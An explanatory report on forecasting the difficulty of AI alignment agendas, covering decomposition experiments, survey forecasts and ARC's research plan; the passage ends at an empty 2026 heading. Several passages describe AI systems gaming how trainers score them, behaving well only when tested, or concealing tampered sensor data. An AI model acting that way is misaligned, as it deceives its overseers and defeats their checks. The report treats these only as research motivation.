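# Does breaking an alignment research agenda into subproblems improve estimates of its difficulty?

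## What an estimate of an alignment agenda's difficulty says

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, including when the systems become too capable for people to check their work directly. A system can perform well in other respects and still fail at this, for example by exploiting a loophole in how its trainers score it or by behaving well only when it detects a test. Researchers disagree widely about how hard the problem is. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for how a single large project to build human-level AI should manage its risks, finds little scientific consensus. It quotes the AI company Anthropic as saying that the difficulty of building safe advanced AI could lie "anywhere on the spectrum from very easy to impossible". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) claims in its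 title that the problem cannot be solved.

A research agenda is a stated goal in alignment research and the work meant to reach it. One example is scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to judge unaided. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), most existing methods for scalable oversight break such a task into smaller ones. Researchers who pursue the agenda therefore have to find a way to divide the task, show that people judge the pieces correctly, and combine the judgments into a verdict on the whole. Each of these is a subproblem, a part of the agenda that researchers can work on, and count as solved or unsolved, separately.

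Someone who wants to know how long scalable oversight will take, or whether it will work, can judge the entire agenda at once (a whole estimate) or judge the subproblems separately and calculate a total (a decomposed estimate). A third option is unpacking, in which the estimator lists the parts before judging the whole and may never put a number on any of them. Splitting is appealing because the parts look easier to judge, though they may not be. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* likewise says that scalable oversight itself helps only if people judge the subtasks more reliably than the main task, and it leaves open how far alignment research tasks meet that condition.

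### Working time, calendar time and the chance of success

"Difficulty" has no natural unit. When Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed AI researchers, they summarized a well-known description of the alignment concern by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and asked how hard the problem was. The answers ran in five steps from "much easier" to "much harder" than other problems in the field. Such an answer conveys an attitude, but no later event could show it to be wrong. An estimate that events can check has to be about one of three things:

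- working time, the hours or years that researchers spend on the problem;
- calendar time, the wait from now until a solution exists;
- the chance of success by a deadline, which in alignment is usually the arrival of AI systems that would be dangerous without the solution.

An agenda can look easy on one measure and hopeless on another. Suppose an agenda needs only two researcher-years of working time, but its decisive experiment requires a kind of AI system that nobody will build for another six years. Its calendar time is then at least six years, and if the world needs the solution within five, the agenda has almost no chance of success. A second agenda might need 300 researcher-years and still meet the deadline if the work can be split among 150 people working in parallel.

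People can also predict a project's hours of work more accurately than its finishing date. In *Backward planning*, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) asked people recruited online to pick a project of their own with a deadline in the next two weeks, such as renovating a bathroom or writing performance reviews. The 125 who finished had predicted 17.39 hours of work on average and reported 17.31, but they finished 2.15 days before the deadline on average, when they had expected to finish 3.25 days before it. The finishing date depends on interruptions, competing tasks and procrastination as well as on the work. Alignment researchers probably can't predict hours this accurately, because nobody has done the task before. Their finishing dates also depend on more than the work, since they wait for computing time, funding, colleagues and models.

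The deadline can also move. The essay *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that AI will make most areas of capabilities research (work on making AI more powerful) ten times faster before it does the same for safety research. Its author had spent about a week on the question and stresses that the forecast is uncertain. If it is right, the deadline could come sooner, which would lower an agenda's chance of success even if its working time stayed the same.

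Calendar time and the chance of success can both be read from the same curve. Let p(t) be the probability that a solution exists by year t. The chance of success by a deadline D is p(D), and the median calendar time is the t at which p(t) reaches 50%. In practice, people's estimates depend on which of the two they are asked for. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. For AI that outperforms people at every task, the 50% point was 17 years away under the first form of the question and 34 years away under the second. Two published estimates can therefore differ by a factor of two only because the question was asked differently.

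The curve may also level off below 100%, because some agendas never succeed. An estimate of "five years" can mean that the agenda will take five years if it works at all, or that it has a 50% chance of succeeding within five years, allowing for the possibility that it never works. An agenda with a 40% chance of ever working has no estimate of the second kind, because its chance of success never reaches 50%.

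### Bias, noise and calibration

Estimates go wrong in more than one way, and splitting an agenda might cure one fault and leave another. Bias is error that runs in one direction on average. Noise is scatter among estimates, which averages out. Take an invented project that lasted 24 months, and three groups of four people who estimated its length beforehand:

| Group | Estimates (months) | Average | Bias | Noise (standard deviation) | Typical error (root mean square) |
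|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 14, 18, 22 | 16 | −8 | 4.5 | 9.2 |
| B | 15, 16, 16, 17 | 16 | −8 | 0.7 | 8.0 |
| C | 16, 20, 28, 32 | 24 | 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The last column follows from the two before it, because the mean squared error equals the squared bias plus the squared standard deviation. A method that turned group A's estimates into group B's would remove nearly all the noise and none of the bias. Group B's estimates are all about eight months too low. Group C's estimates have the most scatter of the three groups but the smallest typical error.

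Splitting could produce the change from A to B because independent errors in the parts partly cancel when the estimator adds them up, so the total scatters less. A tendency shared by all the parts does not cancel. For example, an estimator who divides the 24 months into four equal stages, and guesses four months for each stage that will take six, arrives at 16. "Debiasing", a common term in this literature, means only that the average error has moved toward zero, and a drop in scatter is no evidence of that. Wiese and colleagues define prediction bias as the mean difference between predicted and actual times. Their results include the opposite case to group B. Predictions of working hours had almost no bias, but individual errors had a standard deviation of between 14 and 21 hours, depending on the planning instructions, for projects that took 17 hours on average.

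A known bias is the easier fault to correct. If group B's members learned that their estimates are usually a third too low, they could multiply them by 1.5 and be very accurate. But they would need a record of finished projects to learn this, and alignment is a young field with few finished agendas.

A researcher who gives each of ten subproblems a 70% chance of being solved is well calibrated if about seven are solved, and overconfident if only three are. A single outcome is almost no evidence of calibration, because a 70% forecast should fail three times in ten. This makes a single probability for a whole agenda nearly impossible to score. Giving each subproblem its own probability at least produces more outcomes to score, which would be a benefit even if the estimate for the whole agenda were no more accurate.

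### The planning fallacy and the outside view

The best-documented bias in estimates of time is the planning fallacy, a term from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People expect a task to finish sooner than similar past tasks did, despite knowing about those tasks. The essay *Planning Fallacy* describes a study in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When the researchers asked when they had usually finished such work, the students said one day before the deadline.

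The standard illustration is a story Kahneman tells about his own work in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After a year of weekly meetings, the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years, including the one from Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development. Kahneman then asked Fox how similar teams had fared from the same stage onward. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated the present team slightly below average.

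The team finished the book eight years later. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody used the book. In an earlier account, which *Kahneman's planning anecdote* quotes at length, Kahneman and the economist Dan Lovallo add that no one at the meeting disputed the relevance of Fox's figures, but the group stopped discussing the forecast.

Kahneman and Tversky later called the two ways of forecasting in this story the inside view and the outside view. The inside view reasons from the plan and the particulars of the case. The outside view starts from how similar cases (the reference class) turned out and adjusts from there. The team resembled group B in the table above. Its members' estimates differed by a year at most and were all more than five years too short, so their agreement was very weak evidence of accuracy. They had also left out one of the three quantities because it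 had not occurred to them that they might fail.

The team made a rough decomposed estimate by extrapolating from the time the first two chapters had taken to the number of chapters it planned. The early chapters, Kahneman writes, were easier than the rest, and the plan didn't allow for the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic crises that later stopped work for long periods. An alignment researcher who adds up the expected durations of five subproblems could make the same mistake. But the researcher can split the agenda without taking the inside view, by basing the estimate for each subproblem on how long comparable ones have taken, if there are any.

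One remembered story is weak evidence about forecasting in general, and Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside view in this case a fluke. He argues for the outside view on the grounds that a well-chosen reference class puts a forecast in the right range, but choosing the class is the hard part. Wiese and colleagues cite good results for the method in large construction projects but consider it most applicable in the relatively rare situations where comparable projects are easy to identify. They also describe the results of breaking a task into steps as mixed.

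### Support theory

One problem with probabilities is that they depend on how one describes the event. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. A description's support, written s, is the amount of evidence in its favor that it brings to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). A description that lists the ways A could happen usually has more support than one that only names A, even though both describe the same event.

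Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the idea on doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 physicians at Stanford. Half of the physicians gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and they gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The other half were also given three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. Those three and the new "none of the above" covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above", but received 69% in total. The probability of gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. The longer list may have reminded physicians of diseases they had overlooked, or it may have made familiar ones more vivid. In a second experiment, four groups of physicians in Tel Aviv each judged one of four possible outcomes for a heart patient, from death in the hospital to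 survival for more than ten years. Only one of the four could happen, so the probabilities should have added up to no more than 100%, but the averages added up to 164%.

For an alignment agenda this has an awkward consequence. Suppose that success and failure start with equal support, 3 units each, so that a researcher gives the agenda a 50% chance. A colleague now asks for a list of the ways in which it could fail, and the support for failure rises to 6. The judged chance of success drops to 3/9, or 33%. Had the colleague asked for a list of the ways in which it could succeed, it would have risen to 67%. Listing ways to fail and listing ways to succeed push in opposite directions, and neither list need contain anything that the researcher did not already know. (The theory is about alternatives, any one of which would bring the event about. A list of steps that must all succeed is a different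 structure.)

The effect does not always occur. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues) found that listing typical examples of a category left its judged probability unchanged and that listing atypical ones lowered it. A list of far-fetched ways to fail might therefore make failure seem less likely.

### Change, direction and accuracy

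Splitting an agenda into subproblems improves the estimate of its difficulty only if the new estimate is closer to what happens. The Stanford experiment shows that splitting changed the estimates for one medical case, and in which direction. But nobody compared the 50% or the 69% with the diagnoses that such patients turn out to have, so the large shift could have made the estimates more accurate or less.

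The survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues has the same limitation. Respondents who were asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave, in aggregate, a 50% chance by 2047. Others first estimated dates for four particular occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, and named one they expected to be among the last automated. When then asked when machines could do all occupations, they gave a 50% chance by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. In their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues list thinking through specific examples as one possible cause of the gap, but the questions also differed in wording and stated assumptions, and they do not know which difference mattered. If the examples caused the gap, they moved the forecast about seventy years later, and it is not yet known whether that improved it.

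No controlled test appears to have randomly assigned alignment researchers to estimate an agenda's difficulty either whole or in parts, then compared their estimates with the outcome. Related studies had other aims. The Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people, most of them AI or forecasting specialists, to build "conditional trees", which break a question about AI risk into earlier events that would change the answer. The institute presented the method as a way to find good questions to forecast. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used 28 people with experience in technical AI safety as its human baseline, but they researched known failures and did not forecast how hard that research would be.

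The closest evidence comes from an informal exercise. *Optimistic assumptions, longterm planning and cope* describes how three junior alignment researchers had to plan a complete solution to a level of the puzzle game Baba Is You before making a move, write out the steps and give each a probability. All three decided that the level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption held, gave that assumption about a 70% chance, and were wrong. Each then did the same twice more. If the nine assumptions had had independent 70% chances, all nine would fail about twice in 100,000 tries. A later group that included more experienced people did better. One solved the level at the first attempt, and another failed but had given the plan suitably low odds. Writing out steps and giving each a probability therefore did not protect the first three from severe overconfidence. The exercise can't show whether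 it made them more or less overconfident than a single guess would have, because there was no comparison group that gave odds for a plan without first writing out its steps.

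## Deciding whether to split the question

Unlike the puzzle exercise, experiments on simpler questions have included a comparison group. Since the 1970s, researchers have asked some people to estimate a quantity directly and others to estimate its parts, and checked both sets of estimates against an almanac. Splitting made estimates much more accurate on some questions and much less accurate on others. Whether to split an alignment agenda depends on which of these questions it resembles.

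### Quantities that anyone can look up

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) gave 151 students at the Wharton business school three or five questions each. About half answered directly. The rest answered smaller questions, from which the researchers calculated an answer to the original one. For example, to estimate the number of packs of Polaroid color film used in the United States in 1970, these students estimated the population, the size of the average family, the share of families with a camera, the share of those cameras that were Polaroids, the packs used per owner and the share of film that was color.

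The researchers scored each answer by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer ten times too high or too low scores 10. In 13 comparisons across three groups of students, the decomposed estimates were worse only once, and then only slightly. Splitting helped most on the questions the students knew least about. On the number of American families, the median error was a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 with either method. Another question was about a radio contest for which Philadelphia high schools had sent in 66.5 million postcards. Splitting it reduced one group's median error from a factor of 831 to a factor of 148, which was still too large for the estimate to be useful.

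Some of the gain may come from people thinking more when they answer a list of questions. The researchers told the third group to use the full 15 minutes, and its estimates for the undivided questions about film, tobacco and postcards had about half the error of the second group's. The wording and order of the questions also changed, so time may not be the reason. Two of the researchers and another professor also chose the parts for the students, an advantage that an alignment researcher lacks. Eleven students who split two of the problems themselves did worse on both than 11 who received a ready-made split, but with so few people the difference could be chance.

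Armstrong later concluded that splitting is useful less often than this study suggested. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) began *Judgmental Decomposition* by reanalyzing the 1975 results and those of a 1988 study that MacGregor had co-written. Splitting had greatly reduced the error on nine questions with very large and unfamiliar answers, and had no overall effect on the other six. In the 1988 data, splitting reduced the typical error on six large quantities from a factor of 99.3 to 3.0, but raised it from 1.8 to 2.3 on five smaller and more familiar ones, such as the number of physicians.

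MacGregor and Armstrong then ran their own experiment with ten problems. They recruited 280 participants through advertisements in a university newspaper and randomly assigned them to estimate either the whole or the parts. The participants made 1,078 estimates. The researchers again measured error by dividing the larger number by the smaller, and now called the result the error ratio. For each problem, they took the geometric mean of the error ratios, which a few wild answers distort less than an ordinary average. The last column below divides the error ratio of the whole estimates by that of the decomposed ones, so a figure above 1 means that splitting helped.

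| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Error ratio, whole | Error ratio, decomposed | Whole ÷ decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 1.3 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 0.9 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 | 0.1 |
| Bank failures in 1933* | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 | 0.5 |
| Area, square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 | 20 |
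| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 | 0.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 | 1.3 |
| Auto accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 | 50 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 | 1.7 |
| Bushels of wheat grown per year, worldwide | 4.2 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 | 6.6 |

*The paper prints the year as 1993, apparently a misprint.

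The paper describes the gain on the six large quantities as approximately 20-fold, but that figure comes from subtracting one error ratio from the other for each problem and taking the median, 19.78. Dividing the ratios instead, as in the last column, gives a median gain of about fourfold. By the same calculation, splitting made the error on the four small quantities about one and a half times as large. Only five of the ten differences are statistically significant. In those five, splitting reduced the error for the coin, the area, the auto accidents and the wheat, and increased it for the Argentine immigrants.

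The whole estimates for auto accidents were strongly biased downward. About three-quarters of them were below 1.5 million, when the true figure was 24.1 million. Splitting removed most of that bias, though the size of the gain is doubtful. Another table in the paper shows that a quarter of the decomposed estimates were below about 1.2 million, so the average error ratio must have been at least 2.7, not 1.86. Splitting would still be far ahead on this problem even with an error ratio of 10.

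Splitting the question about Argentine immigrants biased the estimates upward. At least three-quarters of the decomposed estimates were too high, and a quarter were above 500,000 a year. The calculation used the population of the United States, which the median participant misjudged by a factor of about two. Participants also disagreed about each part as much as others disagreed about the answer itself, so estimating the parts gave no advantage, and multiplying them compounded the errors.

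### What an alignment agenda has in common with these questions

MacGregor and Armstrong give three conditions for splitting to work. The whole should be hard to estimate. People should be able to estimate each part with less relative error than the whole. And the errors in the parts should not be strongly correlated, because multiplying two overestimates produces a larger overestimate.

An alignment agenda is hard to estimate, but in the experiments, splitting a hard question did not always improve the estimate. Participants rated their knowledge of Argentine immigration at 2.15 out of 10 and their knowledge of the world's wheat harvest at 2.24, yet splitting made the immigration estimates far worse and the wheat estimates far better. The researchers' explanation is that people have little feel for numbers in the millions or billions, and splitting lets them work with smaller ones. An agenda's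 duration in years has one or two digits, and most people's estimates of its chance of success are ordinary percentages, so in this respect it resembles the questions about bank failures and immigration more than the one about wheat. Very small probabilities might be an exception. The researchers mention one, the chance of dying from botulism in a given year, as another kind of extreme number, but they did not test any.

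Some parts of an agenda are easier to judge than others. In scalable oversight, a researcher can use the time that similar experiments took to estimate how long it will take to test whether people judge small pieces of a task correctly. But nobody has comparable experience of combining thousands of such judgments into a trustworthy verdict on work that no person can check. Even for questions about coins and magazines, it was difficult to choose parts that were easier than the whole. MacGregor and Armstrong examined six of their problems, measuring difficulty by how much participants disagreed, and found that the parts were easier than the whole in only three.

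Correlated errors are probably the worst problem for an agenda. One researcher usually estimates all the subproblems, and is likely to bring the same optimism and the same picture of future AI systems to each. Splitting the agenda in several different ways may not fix this. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that instructed small language models to use six different strategies for Fermi estimation, which means reaching a rough figure from a few simple assumptions. The strategies included scaling down from a national total and multiplying up from a single unit. Estimates of the same quantity shared errors, which limited the benefit of combining them.

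These conditions favor splitting off only the subproblems with good precedents and judging the rest together. MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, advises splitting only when people can estimate the parts "more accurately or more confidently" than the whole. For alignment, these two criteria could conflict, because a researcher can feel confident about a subproblem without any record of being right about similar ones.

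MacGregor and Armstrong also suggest a check that does not require knowing the true answer. Several people estimate the whole, others estimate the parts, and the analyst compares the spread of each set of estimates. If the whole estimates agree more closely than the decomposed ones, the analyst should use the whole estimates. An alignment group could do this in an afternoon, but the check measures only noise and would miss a bias that the estimators share. Kahneman's textbook team, for example, would have passed it easily despite its bias.

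### Confidence in the answer

Even if splitting a question doesn't make an estimate more accurate, it could still help if it gave people a better idea of how wrong they might be. MacGregor and Armstrong asked participants for the probability that each answer was within 10% of the truth. People who estimated the whole expected to be that close 38.9% of the time but were right 10.9% of the time. People who estimated the parts expected to be that close 32.6% of the time but were right 9.0% of the time. Estimating the parts therefore reduced overconfidence from 28.0 to 23.6 percentage points, but only because people were less confident, since they were also right slightly less often. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that the extra work made the problems feel harder.

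Other researchers have asked estimators for a full probability distribution, which gives the chance that the quantity falls in each range. This is closer to what a planner needs from an alignment researcher, who might say that an agenda has a 10% chance of taking under two years and a 10% chance of taking over fifteen. Hora, Dodd and Hora (1993) found that splitting improved the calibration of such distributions. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, they also found splitting more accurate for three quantities, such as a drugstore chain's sales in Hawaii, but all three had true values of at least eight digits, and splitting works best on numbers that large.

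Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) also studied distributions, and gave their participants the US population so that nobody had to guess it. The participants said the parts were easier to estimate than the whole. This supports splitting less than it seems to, because people can find a part easy to estimate and still get it wrong.

### Yes-or-no forecasts

Much of the argument about alignment is over whether some event will happen, such as an agenda succeeding by 2035. A common way to forecast such an event is to list everything that must happen first, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. The pseudonymous writer niplav looked for evidence that this works and found little, as reported in the post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*.

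The post relies mainly on a 2006 review of research on forecasting by judgment, by Lawrence and colleagues. They found surprisingly little work on splitting from the previous 25 years, and only a few studies with a control group that forecast the whole. In one, people continuing a series of figures did better when they estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random part separately. In another, several special events had disturbed a series at the same time, and people did better when they estimated each event's effect separately. The reviewers thought many other proposals for splitting rested on "an act of faith". They also cited a warning that splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when the number of judgments tires people out.

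As niplav points out, separating a trend from a seasonal pattern has little in common with multiplying the probabilities of several events. A forecaster can learn a seasonal pattern from past sales figures, but an agenda's subproblems usually have no such record. Critics argue on theoretical grounds that multiplying probabilities makes events look too unlikely, an objection known as the multiple-stage fallacy. In the post, niplav treats their arguments as decent evidence against the method but cites no experiment that tested them. One commenter thought the answer had to be "it depends", because only some questions have a helpful split.

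The post proposes a small experiment to fill the gap. About four forecasters would spend 20 minutes on each question, and random assignment would determine whether they split it or forecast it some other way. Working in parallel, they could make 70 forecasts in under six hours, but that is probably too few. The usual measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. If scores varied from question to question as much as they did in the language-model test described next, 35 forecasts per method could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.10, so splitting would have to remove most of a good forecaster's error for the experiment to detect the improvement reliably.

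### Tests on language models

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) tested whether subquestions help language models forecast, using 500 yes-or-no questions about events in late 2025, such as court rulings and regulatory decisions. For each one, an AI agent wrote three to five subquestions chosen to be informative about the main question. OpenAI's GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then forecast the main question, once with this material and once without it.

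The Brier score improved from 0.141 without the subquestions to 0.132 with them. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the 500 questions at random, the forecasts with subquestions scored better in 94.4% of the samples. The gain came entirely from calibration. The part of the score that measures calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, while the forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that happened from events that did not.

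This is the largest recent test, but the forecasts made with subquestions also drew on more research. GPT-5 looked up additional information for every subquestion two days after the main research, when there was more news to find. Bosse and colleagues ran the test to find out whether extra effort improves forecasts on their questions. No one multiplied the subforecasts together. Gemini 3 Pro read them and then made a single judgment of the whole, which is closer to what this report calls unpacking than to a decomposed estimate. A fairer comparison would give the other forecasts the same amount of extra research at the same time, without the subquestions.

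Splitting also depends on choosing the right parts, and language models seem to be poor at this. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast 59 college basketball games and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, many times each. They compared the forecasts to find the cruxes, the subquestions that the forecasts disagreed on and that could have changed the conclusion. They also asked a model to name the cruxes in advance. The two lists overlapped less than they did when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

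For the basketball games, the model that generated the cruxes had the same scouting reports as the forecasters, so missing information can't explain the failure. One crux it generated before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky was whether free throws would be decisive. The forecasts actually differed on other points, including how often Iowa State had forced its opponent to lose the ball in an earlier game. The study measures what forecasts disagree about, which may differ from what would make them more accurate. Reber and colleagues also cite a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that scores a crux by how far its answer moves a prediction market. The best model scored 0.016 bits of information, against 0.007 for a baseline that picked moments at random. It is unknown whether alignment researchers are any better at choosing in advance the subproblems that matter.

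*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a test on a subject closer to alignment, predicting from training data whether a model will become misaligned. A "decomposed forecaster" had a Brier score of 0.134 and outperformed all 17 leading language models. But its developers had trained it on the benchmark, while the other models were only prompted, so we can't attribute its success to splitting the question.

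### What AI researchers say about tasks and occupations

The closest evidence on AI researchers themselves comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, where the forecasts for all tasks and for all occupations are about seventy years apart. The research group AI Impacts ran this survey in October 2023, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes it as the most recent large survey of experts as of early 2026.

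The question about tasks had 1,714 respondents and the one about occupations had 774. The surveys of 2016 and 2022 also found a gap of more than sixty years, so it is not an accident of one sample. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the gap is also present in the raw answers, so it doesn't come from the statistical processing. Respondents who were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance gave a median answer of 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. Among those asked for probabilities, the median respondent gave tasks a 50% chance within 40 years and occupations a 10% chance within 50.

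The respondents who first considered particular occupations did something like splitting, but they did not calculate their final answer from the parts. Besides the examples, the questions differed in that only the one about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have taken the automation of an occupation to mean that employers would adopt the machines, although both questions said "Think feasibility, not adoption". This misreading also appears in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which describes the occupations forecast as requiring economic deployment.

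The examples may have caused part of the gap without misleading anyone. Machines can't do every occupation until they can do the most difficult one, so a respondent who names a difficult occupation may notice a delay that they would overlook when asked about tasks. An alignment researcher who lists subproblems that must all be solved could notice the slowest one in the same way. But a respondent with a vivid example of a hard occupation in mind could also give too late a date. Adamczewski treats the two questions as versions of one question and weights them equally. He also uses a different method of averaging, and the resulting median is 2073. This is a reasonable summary of the responses, but it can't show which version produced the better forecast.

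To isolate the effect of the examples, a survey would have to ask everyone the same final question and randomly choose who first estimates dates for particular occupations. AI Impacts could easily add this to its next survey.

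## Listing an agenda's subproblems

In most experiments on splitting, the researchers chose the parts for the participants. Someone who splits an alignment agenda has to find the parts first. One way is to work backward from the goal, listing what would be enough to reach it, then what would be enough to achieve each item on the list, until the list contains problems a researcher could start on.

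The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that works mainly on theory, has published at least three such lists since 2022. ARC wants to explain mathematically why a neural network behaves as it does. A network's behavior comes from as many as trillions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts automatically. People mostly learn what a network will do by running it. ARC does not expect anyone to be able to read its explanations, but it hopes a computer could find them, check them and use them to predict what a network would do in untested situations.

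### The 2024 diagram

The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024), by Jacob Hilton, presents the agenda's subproblems in a diagram with four levels of detail. The first level contains only the goal, alignment. ARC looks for methods that would keep working as systems become more capable. When a method depends on something unknown, such as how future systems will generalize, ARC assumes the worst case.

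The second level divides the goal into two subproblems. Alignment robustness means that a system stays aligned in situations unlike its training. A system would lack this if it behaved well only because it had worked out how its trainers scored it, and stopped behaving well when it noticed signs that training was over. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting a system to report what it believes rather than what it predicts a person would think. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts camera footage to help prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may predict that the footage will look fine, even though it has information showing that the footage no longer matches what is happening in the bank.

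The third level has a single item, heuristic explanations, which sits beneath both subproblems. A heuristic explanation is a mathematical argument that makes a behavior unsurprising without proving that it must occur. Mathematicians already use such arguments informally. For example, they believe that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two because of a short argument about how thinly the primes are spread. ARC wants a formal version that applies to neural networks because it thinks proofs about large networks are unrealistic.

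The fourth level adds two uses for these explanations. One is low probability estimation, or estimating how often a model would produce a rare kind of output. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a developer who tests a million inputs will almost certainly see nothing, and searching for the dangerous input may also fail if it is as hard to guess as a password. The developer could still learn from an explanation of the model that the catastrophe is possible and roughly how likely it is. The other use is mechanism distinction, or telling whether an output was produced in the normal way. ARC's main approach to it was mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD). In the bank example, a computer would first explain why the footage usually looks fine, then flag any case where it looks fine for a different reason.

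### Which parts are necessary

An arrow in the diagram means only that solving one problem should help to solve another. In a footnote, Hilton distinguishes conjunctive subproblems, which must all be solved to solve the main problem, from disjunctive ones, where solving any one is enough. An estimator needs to know which kind each subproblem is, because adding a conjunctive subproblem makes success less likely, while adding a disjunctive one makes it more likely. Hilton says that the kind varies from case to case and doesn't label the arrows, but his descriptions show which kind most of them are.

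Either low probability estimation or mechanism distinction might be enough to achieve alignment robustness. In the diagram, ELK depends on mechanism distinction alone. Alignment robustness is probably not enough to reach the main goal, because it keeps a system aligned in new situations but doesn't make it aligned in familiar ones. ELK could help with both tasks.

Everything above heuristic explanations depends on them, and ARC must both define an explanation formally and find an efficient way to search for one. Having two routes to alignment robustness therefore reduces the risk of failure less than it seems to, because a failure to find explanations would block both. Other methods might still estimate small probabilities. In ARC's experiments on small language models, a method inspired by heuristic explanations did better than random sampling but no better than searching for inputs that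 trigger the rare behavior. But if such a search succeeded where explanations failed, the success would count for a different agenda.

Dmitry Vaintrob, a researcher with a background in mathematics, objected to making heuristic explanations the bottom item. He agreed that they were worth studying but saw no strong evidence that the other items should depend on them. He compared this to the physicist Stephen Wolfram's belief that simple programs called cellular automata can be the basis for a theory of all physics. Vaintrob argued that anyone can draw a diagram with a favorite idea at the root, and that the drawing is no evidence that the idea belongs there.

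Hilton replied that this was probably the best critique of the agenda since ARC began working on heuristic explanations. He separated four versions of the bottom item, from least to most specific. He was comfortable defending the least specific, which is roughly that ARC should look for a mathematical notion of explanation rather than stories that people can follow. He thought the most specific was probably too narrow and that ARC had focused on it too much. Two people who each assign a probability to "heuristic explanations" could therefore be judging different versions.

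### Empirical regularities

The most detailed criticism is David Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). Matolcsi was a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. He left because he had doubts about the agenda, and wrote the critique with ARC's support.

Much of it concerns empirical regularities, which Hilton had placed last among seven "further subproblems" outside the diagram. These are facts that a network learned from data and that have no deeper explanation inside it. When GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama", the reason lies in American history and can't be found by studying the network. We have to take some facts of this kind as given in an explanation, but if we take too many, the explanation becomes useless. "The model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to" could also pass for a fact learned from data, and a deceptive model might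 fit that description perfectly.

A second item, capacity allocation, has a similar difficulty. Explaining everything about a model would take too much compute, so ARC's search for explanations has to concentrate on behavior that matters for safety. Matolcsi imagines a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned a theory that connects the two. A search for the best explanation might use all its compute rediscovering Newton's law of gravity and never reach the part of the model that plans to deceive people.

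Matolcsi noticed that colleagues often postponed their hardest questions until they could solve the question of empirical regularities. ARC was avoiding that question because it had no real way to make progress on it, and Matolcsi came to see it as the point where the project would most likely fail. Matolcsi believed that people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success. A footnote gives Matolcsi's own estimate as "~0%" and adds that, with so much at stake, any higher number would have been a reason to go back to working at ARC. This is a reason not to want a higher number, but it is not evidence that a higher number would be wrong, so the estimate is more useful as a sign of strong pessimism than as a forecast.

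Hilton first replied that the case for the agenda did not depend on low probability estimation or MAD, because if ARC developed a formal framework that worked convincingly on neural networks, it would probably be useful for something. Matolcsi answered that even this smaller goal would require a way to handle empirical regularities. That problem had come at the end of a supplementary list, but after more thought Hilton agreed that ARC could not avoid it in any realistic application, because any realistic model learns from real data. He still thought it no harder than the rest of the agenda, and easier to tackle once ARC had working explanations, but he now wanted some work on both in parallel.

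### The 2026 list

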